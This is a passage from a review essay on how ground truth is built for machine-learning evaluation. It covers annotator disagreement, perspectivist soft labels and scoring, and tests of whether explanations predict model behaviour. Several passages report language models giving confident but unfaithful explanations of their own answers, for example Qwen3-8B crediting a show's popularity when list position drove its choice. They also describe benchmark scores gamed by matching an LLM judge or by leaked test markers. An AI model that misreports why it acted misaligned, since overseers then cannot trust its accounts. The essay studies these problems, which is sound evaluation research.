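"Funny" is at the other end. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, sees no sense in the idea that a situation could be definitely funny or unfunny if people could never, even in principle, recognise that it was. If everyone who understands a joke and is in the mood for jokes finds it dull, it is hard to say what could make it funny.

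Toxicity falls somewhere between the two because the word covers several things. Some are facts that annotators' labels don't determine, such as whether the writer of "You are sick at this game" meant an insult, or whether the comment drove its recipient out of the chat. But whether the comment is offensive seems to depend partly on how people in that chat's community would take it. Annotators from outside the community can still be wrong about this, so it makes some sense to treat labels as evidence even when human responses are part of the fact.

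The amount of agreement among labelers doesn't show whether there is a fact independent of their labels. Radiologists may disagree about a tumour that is really there, and a whole audience may laugh at the same joke even if its being funny depends only on people's reactions. Wright points out in the 3:16 interview that there can be independent facts our best methods can't settle.

Disagreement about taste may be different in kind. In *Intuitionism Realism Relativism and Rhubarb*, Wright (2006) describes the ordinary view of such disputes, in which two people have incompatible attitudes, neither need be mistaken, and both can rationally keep their opinions after discovering the disagreement. Wright adds that it is controversial how far these disputes extend, for example into ethics. If some disputes about toxicity are like this, an algorithm that assigns a high error rate to an annotator who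 disagrees with the others is treating a difference in attitude as an error. The view that labels are evidence therefore needs a separate defence for each label, which is easy to give for "tumour" and much harder for "offensive".

### Whether the label measures what it is named for

Even where there is an independent fact, the labels may measure a different one. A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is named for. Suppose every annotator marks a comment as toxic exactly when it contains a swear word. They will agree perfectly, and the Dawid–Skene model will estimate that they are highly accurate, but their "toxic" label will measure swearing. It will include friendly banter that contains swear words and leave out a politely worded threat.

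Links between pages are extremely useful for web search. Yet Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that several teams tried using links in the early web tests of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, and concluded that they did not help or even made results worse. The tests' tasks and criteria for a relevant page did not resemble what people do on the web, so better labelling by the same criteria would not have helped.

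Thomas and colleagues argue that when human labels and a language model's labels rank two systems differently, someone has to compare both with a more valid source to find out which labels are wrong. For search, they reserve the word "gold" for the judgements of people who know the topic and needed the information themselves. These judgements are expensive. One TREC test typically takes six contractors two to four weeks and covers only a few tens of queries, so most evaluations rely on third parties who guess what the searcher wanted.

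### Testing a theory with its own labels

Labels can also fail as independent evidence because the theory being tested was used to make them. Riezler (2014), in *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics*, illustrates this with a seesaw. According to the law of the lever, a seesaw balances when weight times distance from the pivot has the same total on both sides. Testing the law on a seesaw full of children requires knowing their weights. But if they can only be weighed on a beam balance, the measurements already assume the law of the lever. A spring scale would avoid this circularity because it works on a different principle.

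Riezler argues that researchers who study language can end up in the same position. Linguists distinguish what a sentence presupposes from what it entails partly by negating the sentence. "Ann stopped smoking" and "Ann did not stop smoking" both suggest that Ann used to smoke, so her past smoking is a presupposition. Suppose experts label sentences with this negation test, and then build the same test into the inputs of a classifier. The classifier will match the labels well, which shows that the experts applied the test consistently but is not evidence that the test captures a real distinction in how people use language. This circularity is hardest to notice when the experts share unwritten habits.

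The same thing can happen with AI judges. Before one TREC test in 2024, two researchers knew that the organisers were using a language-model tool to judge relevance. They submitted a system that reordered its search results according to that tool's output. Thomas and colleagues report that the system scored well, but its score was little evidence that searchers would have liked the results.

Riezler proposes three solutions. Researchers can use annotators without specialist training, who need instructions in plain words. They can also measure how much a system helps with an outside task. When other researchers compared tools for analysing grammar by how much they improved a biomedical search engine, the ranking differed from the one based on expert labels. Finally, researchers can use data that people produced for their own purposes, such as existing translations.

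Riezler expects the use of untrained annotators to remove the circularity because technical terms can't be passed directly to them. This seems too optimistic, since instructions can convey a theory without using its terms. For example, the crowd workers who annotated e-SNLI didn't need to know any linguistics to follow a rule that they could highlight words only in the second sentence. Outside tasks offer a firmer check, as long as success in the task doesn't depend on the same guidelines.

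### Using outcomes instead of expert grades

Medicine sometimes allows such a check. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021). Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a joint disease, from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the study's American data, Black patients reported far more knee pain than other patients, and differences in grade explained little of the gap. The extra pain came either from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grades didn't capture.

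To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain reports from their X-rays. The reports came from a questionnaire that scores each knee from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean worse pain. They developed the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients. The table shows the average gap in pain scores between groups, before and after adjusting for each measure of severity.

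| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for radiologists' grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's prediction for 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which suggests that it was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting pain from that. Its advantage held up when the researchers reduced its predictions to five levels, so it did not come just from using a finer scale. The mix of patients in the training set mattered too. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while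 networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained an average of 4.9 times as much.

This is good evidence that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, but it doesn't show that radiologists misread the X-rays. They may have measured joint damage quite well by the standards of their scale. The mistake would then be to treat the grade as a measure of everything in the knee that can hurt.

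Patients' reports can expose that mistake, but they can't replace the grade as a description of the joint. The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), who trained similar networks on more than 50,000 knee X-rays from the same research project, note that factors outside the knee also affect how patients perceive pain. A surgeon therefore can't determine from a pain score how worn the cartilage is, or whether an operation would help. When Pierson and colleagues replaced the grade with the network's predictions in a simulation, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, and could not assess how using the predictions would affect patients.

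The pain score is also a human label, but it comes from the patient instead of a radiologist. Patients are better placed to judge their own pain, much as searchers are better placed to judge whether they found what they needed. The researchers still relied on the radiologists, training the network to predict the grade and 18 other features of the X-ray alongside pain, to guide it towards medically meaningful patterns.

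Outcomes need construct validity as much as labels do. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions an algorithm for allocating health resources that may disadvantage Black patients because it uses health costs as its measure of health. If one group gets less treatment for the same illness, its lower costs will look like better health. Other labels, such as whether a joke is funny, have no later event to check them against.

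An outcome also doesn't show how a model reached its prediction. The researchers covered parts of an X-ray and found that the prediction depended on the knee joint, as they had hoped, but they could not determine which features of the knee the network used.

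## The view that disagreement belongs in the standard

On this view, there may be no right answer to whether "You are sick at this game" is abusive. The three-to-two vote is itself the reference label, and a model does well if it predicts that about 60% of people would call the comment abusive.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) defend this view with examples from their work on medical texts. Annotators read a sentence and chose the relation it expressed between two terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans, to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed either, so better annotators would not have settled the matter.

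Disagreement among annotators can also show how clearly a sentence expresses a relation. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They were divided between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about the wartime use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were in short supply, because readers have to infer what antibiotics do. Even if "treats" had won both votes, the first sentence would be a much clearer example of that relation.

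To keep the information in workers' disagreement, Aroyo and Welty count the votes for each relation and divide each count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If eight workers choose "treats" and six choose "prevents", the divisor is √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the sentence scores 0.8 for "treats" and 0.6 for "prevents". The scores can add up to more than 1 because a sentence may express both relations. Unclear sentences get less weight in training and testing.

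*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement between annotators that is not due to mistakes. For example, someone asked whether everything is okay might reply, "I'm just mad at my agent." One annotator could reasonably take this as a yes and another as a no. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers can't all be right.

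Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) call the general approach perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In an earlier version with the same title, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish a weak form, which collects many labels but still reduces them to one, from a strong form, which keeps them all through training or evaluation. They apply both forms to medicine as well as language. Studies they cite found kappas of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia (restricted blood flow) from recordings of brain activity. Even if each slide has a correct grade, a doctor may want to know that colleagues would disagree about it.

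High agreement can come from the way researchers run the task, as with the highlighting rules for e-SNLI. Aroyo and Welty describe an older dataset whose guidelines counted a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from "the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital, though it can easily mean that she had left. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) add in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, that crowd workers may hide their own judgements and guess what the client wants, because an unusual answer can cost them their pay.

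A majority vote can also repeatedly discard the judgments of the same group. Munir and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members called more posts aggressive than student annotators did. A panel with more students than community members would tend to record the students' view, however many posts it labelled.

### Reporting a split and denying a single truth

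The modest claim in this literature is that researchers should report the distribution of labels when careful annotators keep disagreeing. Plank accepts a single reference label for questions on which people largely agree, such as what the capital of Italy is. A much stronger claim is that no reference label simply records a fact. Aroyo and Welty write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth, including those based on direct measurement.

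Högberg and colleagues give examples from research on Mars. One team catalogued fresh craters, and counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without it and a later image with it. Another team trained a model to sort the surface into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into 5, a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing what the labels are for, such as choosing a landing site for a rover.

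These cases show that people choose the question, and that an accuracy figure means little without it, but they do not show that people also choose the answer. The same patch of ground can belong to a narrow type on one map and a broad type on the other, just as Rome is in both Italy and Europe. Högberg and colleagues also say that some "genuinely fresh" craters were probably labelled "not fresh", which makes sense only if a crater's age does not depend on the catalogue.

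Aroyo and Welty face a similar problem. They report accuracies of 81% for the crowd and 79% for experts. In one kind of mistake, experts marked haemophilia as the cause of a joint disease because they knew that it was, although the sentence did not say so. Aroyo and Welty call this a mistake because of what the sentence says, not because of how many people read it differently, although they could define a mistake as a departure from consensus.

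The modest claim therefore doesn't support the strong one. Disagreement about toxicity is not evidence about craters, and the argument from researchers' choices would apply even if annotators never disagreed. The strong claim also gives no special support to distributions of labels, because these too depend on whom researchers ask and which answers they offer. The modest claim itself relies on a fact about how a particular group would answer a particular question. Högberg and colleagues' practical advice is still good. They recommend building several sets of reference labels for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each.

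### Scoring against a distribution

Researchers who use soft labels, which record the split, call a single answer a hard label. A common way to score a model against a soft label is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of annotators who chose answer k, qₖ is the probability the model gives that answer, and lower scores are better. The table applies this score to the gaming comment, with annotators split 60/40. It also shows the squared difference between the model's probability of "abusive" and the share of annotators who chose it.

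| Model's answer (abusive/not abusive) | Matches the majority? | Cross-entropy | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| 60/40 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 50/50 | Tie | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 40/60 | No | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Scoring by majority label gives the models in the top two rows the same mark. Cross-entropy scores the first model worse because it gave only a 1% probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. Cross-entropy even ranks the 40/60 model, which gets the majority label wrong, well above the 99/1 model. The best possible score here is 0.67 rather than zero because the annotators are divided.

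A model that answers 50/50 to everything would look almost perfect on this comment, so the test also needs items that annotators agree on. If all annotators call a comment abusive, the 50/50 answer still scores 0.69, but an answer of 99% abusive scores 0.01 (lower is better).

Another soft score that Plank lists, entropy correlation, measures whether a model is more uncertain on items that divide people more. It treats 60/40 and 40/60 splits as equivalent, so it can't show whether the model favors the label most people chose. Plank also found that most papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement still tested them against hard labels.

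### How many annotators a distribution needs

Five annotators may reveal a disagreement, but they are too few to measure its extent reliably. If 60% of a large group would call a comment abusive, about 32% of random five-person panels from that group would have a majority for "not abusive". Basile and colleagues suggest using at least 12 raters for yes-or-no questions if researchers want statistically significant majorities.

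Aroyo and Welty found that the overall pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. In one test on 30 sentences, the pattern was the same with 20 and 30 workers but different with 10. They combined the votes from all the sentences, so each individual sentence may need more than 15 workers. They expect the number to vary between subject areas.

Comparing two models can take many more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) reports that even 5 to 10 are too few for many common measures. Raters also have habits, such as strictness, that carry over from one item to the next. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took these habits into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot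 conversations. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20.

Few projects can afford 100 raters for every item, so Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, look for the best trade-off between more items and more raters per item. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, about 1,000 annotations can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters. Researchers who score against the majority answer need many items with a few raters each, while those who want to capture the range of opinion need fewer items with many more raters on each.

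### Testing models where people disagree

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, scored models separately on questions where annotators agreed and questions where they disagreed. They used 300 TikTok posts connected with the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany, that the platform had removed. Annotators answered five questions about each post. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for missing labels, and set the threshold at 0.667. Agreement was above the threshold on whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it was about Saxony (0.74). It was below the threshold on whether the post was mainly meant to entertain (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48) and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38).

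F1 against the majority label measures performance on the agreed questions, and higher is better. The Brier score measures performance on the disputed ones. It is the average squared difference between the model's probability for a label and the share of annotators who chose it, so lower is better. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Political (F1) | Saxony (F1) | Entertaining (Brier) | Intolerant (Brier) | Reflective (Brier) |
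|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the largest models tend to do best where people agree, but often do worse than medium-sized models where people disagree. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The medium-sized Gemma model clearly beat the largest one on two of the disputed questions, but the medium-sized Qwen model did so only on intolerance. That Qwen model had the lowest F1 of all six models on both agreed questions, but the best score on intolerance. Ranking the models by majority labels would have hidden that strength.

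All six models did poorly on entertainment, with Brier scores worse than 0.25. As Ruiz and colleagues describe the Brier score, a model that always answered 50% could never do worse than 0.25. The study also classifies questions, rather than posts, as agreed or disputed, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in agreement.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing items within the same task. It uses 225 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI is based. Five annotators judged whether a photo caption implied a second sentence, contradicted it or left it open. Later, they judged the second sentence against the photo itself. Each time, they gave a label, a reason and a confidence rating, which produced 2,250 annotations.

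Thirteen models did the same task, and they matched the majority less often when the vote was closer than 4–1. Even a perfect model would show some of that drop, because a different five people might have reversed a 3–2 vote. But the models' uncertainty was also a poor guide to which items were contentious. The median rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

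The annotators seldom seemed to be guessing. When they split 3–2 on a caption, their average confidence was 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. This fits the idea that many splits come from different readings of the sentence, although confident people can still be wrong.

### Several rationales for one label

People can also agree on a label for different reasons, which comparing labels alone would not reveal. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of reasons. Each pair came from one person who judged the same sentence against the caption and then against the photograph. In 234 pairs both the label and the reason stayed the same, and in 157 the label stayed the same but the reason changed. The photograph gave the annotators new evidence, so this doesn't prove that one input can support several good reasons.

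*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper on the explanations that language models give of their own answers. It argues that tests of plausibility should accept several valid explanations, especially on subjective tasks. Testing against a single reference rationale penalises a good explanation that gives a different reason. The paper adds that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise. An explanation that uses medical terms may convince a patient even though a doctor would spot a mistake in it.

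Suppose two annotators call "Go back to the tutorial, you muppet" abusive. One highlights "you muppet" as the rationale, and the other highlights "Go back to the tutorial". An explanation that highlights "Go back to the tutorial" has an F1 of 0 against the first rationale and 1 against the second. Its overall score depends on how researchers combine the two annotations. Averaging the scores gives 0.5, merging the rationales gives 0.83, and taking the best match gives 1.

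Scoring an explanation against the annotator it matches best seems fairest when each annotator's rationale would be enough by itself. But with more annotators, an explanation is more likely to match one of them by luck, so researchers should also check how well each annotator's highlights match the others'. Averaging the highlights instead, as Mathew and colleagues did for HateXplain, would give both phrases here half weight, a rationale that neither annotator offered.

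### Mistakes and decisions

Perspectivists do not accept every answer as a valid perspective, since some answers are mistakes. If one of five annotators clicks the wrong button, the reference label becomes an 80/20 split, and a model that puts all its probability on the correct answer is penalised. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) want researchers to state in advance which disagreements are acceptable. For a painting of a bird, "painting" and "bird" are both reasonable labels, but "cat" is not. Researchers can also screen annotators with unambiguous test items, or check whether they give the same answer twice, without requiring them to agree with the majority.

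Aroyo and Welty label workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences, and report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying bad workers. But the only member of a minority group on a panel could fit the same description. Recruiting more people from that group would help, since they could then agree with one another.

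These replies work, but they weaken the strong claim. "Cat" is unacceptable because there is no cat in the painting, and it would still be unacceptable if several annotators chose it. So a distribution of labels can be the standard only within limits set by something other than the annotators' choices. Even then, as Plank acknowledges, telling errors from real variation is an open problem.

The other objection is a practical one, that a moderator must either remove the comment or leave it up. Fleisig and colleagues reply that societies often act together without agreeing, so disagreement does not rule out a single decision. It does mean that someone should choose the decision rule openly instead of defaulting to a majority vote. Suppose a platform thinks that removing a comment wrongs each person who finds it harmless twice as much as keeping it wrongs each person who finds it abusive. It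 should then remove a comment only if more than two-thirds of people find it abusive, so "You are sick at this game" would stay. Applying this rule requires knowing what share of people find the comment abusive, which a majority label does not record.

Sometimes a better answer removes the need to choose between annotators' preferences. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one annotator who prefers a chatbot answer because it is not discriminatory, and another who prefers a different answer because it is concise. An answer with both qualities could satisfy both annotators.

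Whoever sets the rule must also decide whose answers to count. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which altering the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators changed 14% of toxicity classifications. For the gaming comment, the platform would have to decide whether its players' answers should count for more than those of people who have never heard "sick" used as praise.

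## The view that a correct explanation predicts the model

Some researchers count an explanation as correct to the extent that it helps someone predict what the model will do with new inputs. The reference label for each new input is therefore the model's own answer. For example, a platform can find out whether its moderation model would flag "You are great at this game" by running the model on the comment, without asking annotators.

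Judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model avoids many of the problems with human labels. Annotators may split three to two over whether a comment is abusive, but the model's answer is on record, and nobody needs to know the right one. The standard also works when the model is wrong, which answers Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that gold labels show only what a model should have done. And people don't have to recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, because they can test its predictions. If the moderation model reacts to "You are", it should flag "You are great at this game" and pass "Sick goal, well played". If it reacts to "sick", it should do the opposite. Running the model on both comments shows which explanation to trust.

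Many people also want an explanation to help them predict what the model will do. A moderator who knows that the model overreacts to "You are" can expect false alarms on compliments. Researchers can test any kind of explanation by how well it predicts the model, so Hong and Roth (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that this test provides a common way to compare highlighted words with written reasons.

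### Measuring the gain

The usual test relies on counterfactuals, which here means inputs that resemble the original but differ in some respect. It has five steps:

1. Researchers give the model an input, such as a description of a patient, and collect its answer and an explanation of that answer.
2. They choose a similar input, such as a patient who differs only in age.
3. A predictor, which can be a person or another model, sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the changed input, and guesses how the model will answer the changed input.
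4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
5. The researchers run the model on the changed input and check both guesses.

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is 9 percentage points. But a predictor that starts at 70% can improve by 30 points at most, so the explanations delivered 9/30, or 30%, of the possible improvement. This is the normalised gain:

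normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A normalised gain of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative one means that they misled the predictor. The same 9-point rise would be a larger normalised gain if the predictor had started at 90%, since it would be 90% of the possible improvement. The measure becomes unstable when the predictor starts close to 100%, because a few lucky guesses can change it a lot. A rise from 98% to 99%, for example, is a normalised gain of 0.5.

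The true ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because many language models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently on different runs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calculated that even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

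In an older form of the test, the predictor guesses the model's answer to the original input. An explanation that ends with "so the answer is no" leaks the answer, so it scores perfectly even if it explains nothing. Such an explanation may still be good, but its score doesn't show whether it is. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI.

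The paper's remedy is to check whether a predictor can work out the model's answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation leaks. Researchers compute the gain separately for examples with leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the plain average of the two. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, with a gain of 30 points, and the other 10 have a gain of 2 points. The overall gain is about 27 points, but the adjusted gain is 16. The adjusted result is noisier because the ten examples count as much as the other ninety.

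Sun takes a simpler precaution and gives the predictor only highlighted words from the input, which add no new text. But the choice of words could still reveal the answer, for example if a tool highlighted the first word of every flagged comment and the last word of every unflagged one.

Using a changed input closes most of the loophole, because the predictor knows the original answer in both rounds. The loophole can reopen if the two inputs are too closely related. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the changed input is a second question about the same Wikipedia passage. One model's reasoning about the first question included the remark that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office was founded. After seeing the reasoning, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would decline to answer, but this took no insight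 into how the model reads a passage.

### Do models' own explanations help?

Language models can explain their own answers in plain words. In 2026, several teams measured whether these explanations help predict the models' behavior, and their results conflict.

The most favourable result came from Mayne and colleagues in February. They gave 18 models short descriptions and asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. Most of the changed inputs were other real records that differed from the original in at most two details. The researchers collected 7,000 pairs from seven datasets and used five models as predictors. Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%.

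All five predictors guessed wrong after 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

A month earlier, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had tested people as well as models. Their 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-ups to yes-or-no questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up was whether they could if someone had altered them to the size, shape and weight of pins. The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be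 chance with 100 questions of each of seven kinds. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up.

Explanations raised the accuracy of model predictors in the January study far more than that of the volunteers, by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, but mostly because the models guessed more often. The models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 guessed 57% of the time without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%.

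*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) took its cases mainly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI agent searched models' responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in some code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Predictors saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear-cut, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

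Karvonen and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and found that their explanations did not help any of five predictors. The researchers then trained both models on explanations based on the agent's experiments. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Tools that read the model's activations did no better, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked a true claim above a false one 81.4% of the time from the conversation alone, and 81.2% when it could also look up descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Those descriptions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 79.3% to 74.6%.

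### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain why their results are so much worse than the February ones. A patient description contains about nine details. An explanation of the diagnosis will mention several of them, and the changed description alters one or two. In an open conversation, the cause of a response could be almost anything in a long text. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its written reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show being a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

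The February results support this account, since they vary widely between tasks. The average normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B were worse than no explanation (−30.4%). Mayne and colleagues also tried written questions about social stereotypes, using another model to produce the changed versions. Qwen3-32B's gain on these was 9.4%, compared with 35.6% in the main test.

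The choice of cases probably matters too. Karvonen and colleagues searched for behaviour that looked odd, so they probably collected many cases where the obvious reason for an answer was not the real one. Ordinary medical records should contain fewer such cases. Differences between predictors are unlikely to be the full explanation, because in August the untrained models' explanations did not help even the weakest predictors.

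The type of explanation also matters, though not consistently. In June, Hong and Roth found that step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while a justification written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Pointing out the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 points, and pointing out the most influential word added almost nothing. But when Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations meant for users helped more than the raw reasoning, which was about five times as long.

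### Predicting when a feature is active

Researchers apply the same idea to features inside a network. They give a language model a description of a feature, such as "insults", and test whether the model can predict when the feature is active, rather than asking people whether the description is a good one. They check the predictions against the feature's real activity, so the test needs no human labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three common versions of the test.

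In simulation, the scorer (the language model that reads the description) predicts how active the feature is on each token, on a scale of 1 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. If a feature's activity on "You are sick at this game" is 6 on "sick", 2 on "game" and 0 elsewhere, a scorer that predicts 9 for "sick" and 1 for every other word gets a correlation of 0.94. The score is high even though the predictions are on the wrong scale, because correlation depends only on the pattern of activity.

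Detection takes less compute. The scorer reads whole passages and uses the description to pick out those in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the description. A vague description such as "rude messages" might do well in detection but badly in fuzzing, because it doesn't specify which words in a message activate the feature.

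*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in these scores. A difference between two published scores may therefore have little to do with the descriptions.

### High scores without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found the more basic problem that the way researchers build the test items can reveal the answers.

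Chen studied fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of features. In passages where the feature is active, the site's software marks only the tokens with strong activity. Passages where the feature is inactive have no such tokens, so the software chooses tokens to mark at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activity in the active passages. This is usually higher than the number with strong activity, so inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

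A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. It answers "no" when a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. The rule never reads the description or even the passage. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features from the language model GPT-2 small, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones, so guessing gives 0.5.)

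The rule had some advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks on inactive passages. A version that inferred this number from the marks in each test still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The same comparison was inconclusive on a newer model, for which the site had only 27 stored tests.

Simulation tests can have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages so that the feature's activity usually peaks at the middle token. Always guessing the middle token, without using the description, gives a correlation of about 0.72 with the real activity, while Jev, a commercial model that Chen used as a scorer, reached only 0.48 with the descriptions.

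The language models may have reached their scores without counting marks. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, no better than chance, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so that model evidently had not depended on the marks. A score of 0.838 is not enough to establish this, because a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

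Chen also did not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. A test planned in advance compared Jev's ranking of 49 features on the stored passages with its ranking on passages cut at random points. The rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, and the test did not show that the middle-token clue had reordered the features. This is only weak evidence that the clue had no effect on the ranking, because the same test missed the clue in all 200 trials when Chen planted it for half of the features.

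Chen proposes that researchers report each score next to the best score that any rule can get on the same items without the description. A score would count as evidence about a description only if it beats that baseline and a scorer given a shuffled description, taken from another feature, does not. Good scorers can meet this standard. On the passages cut at random points, Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while always guessing the same position gave at most 0.015.

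### Right predictions for the wrong reason

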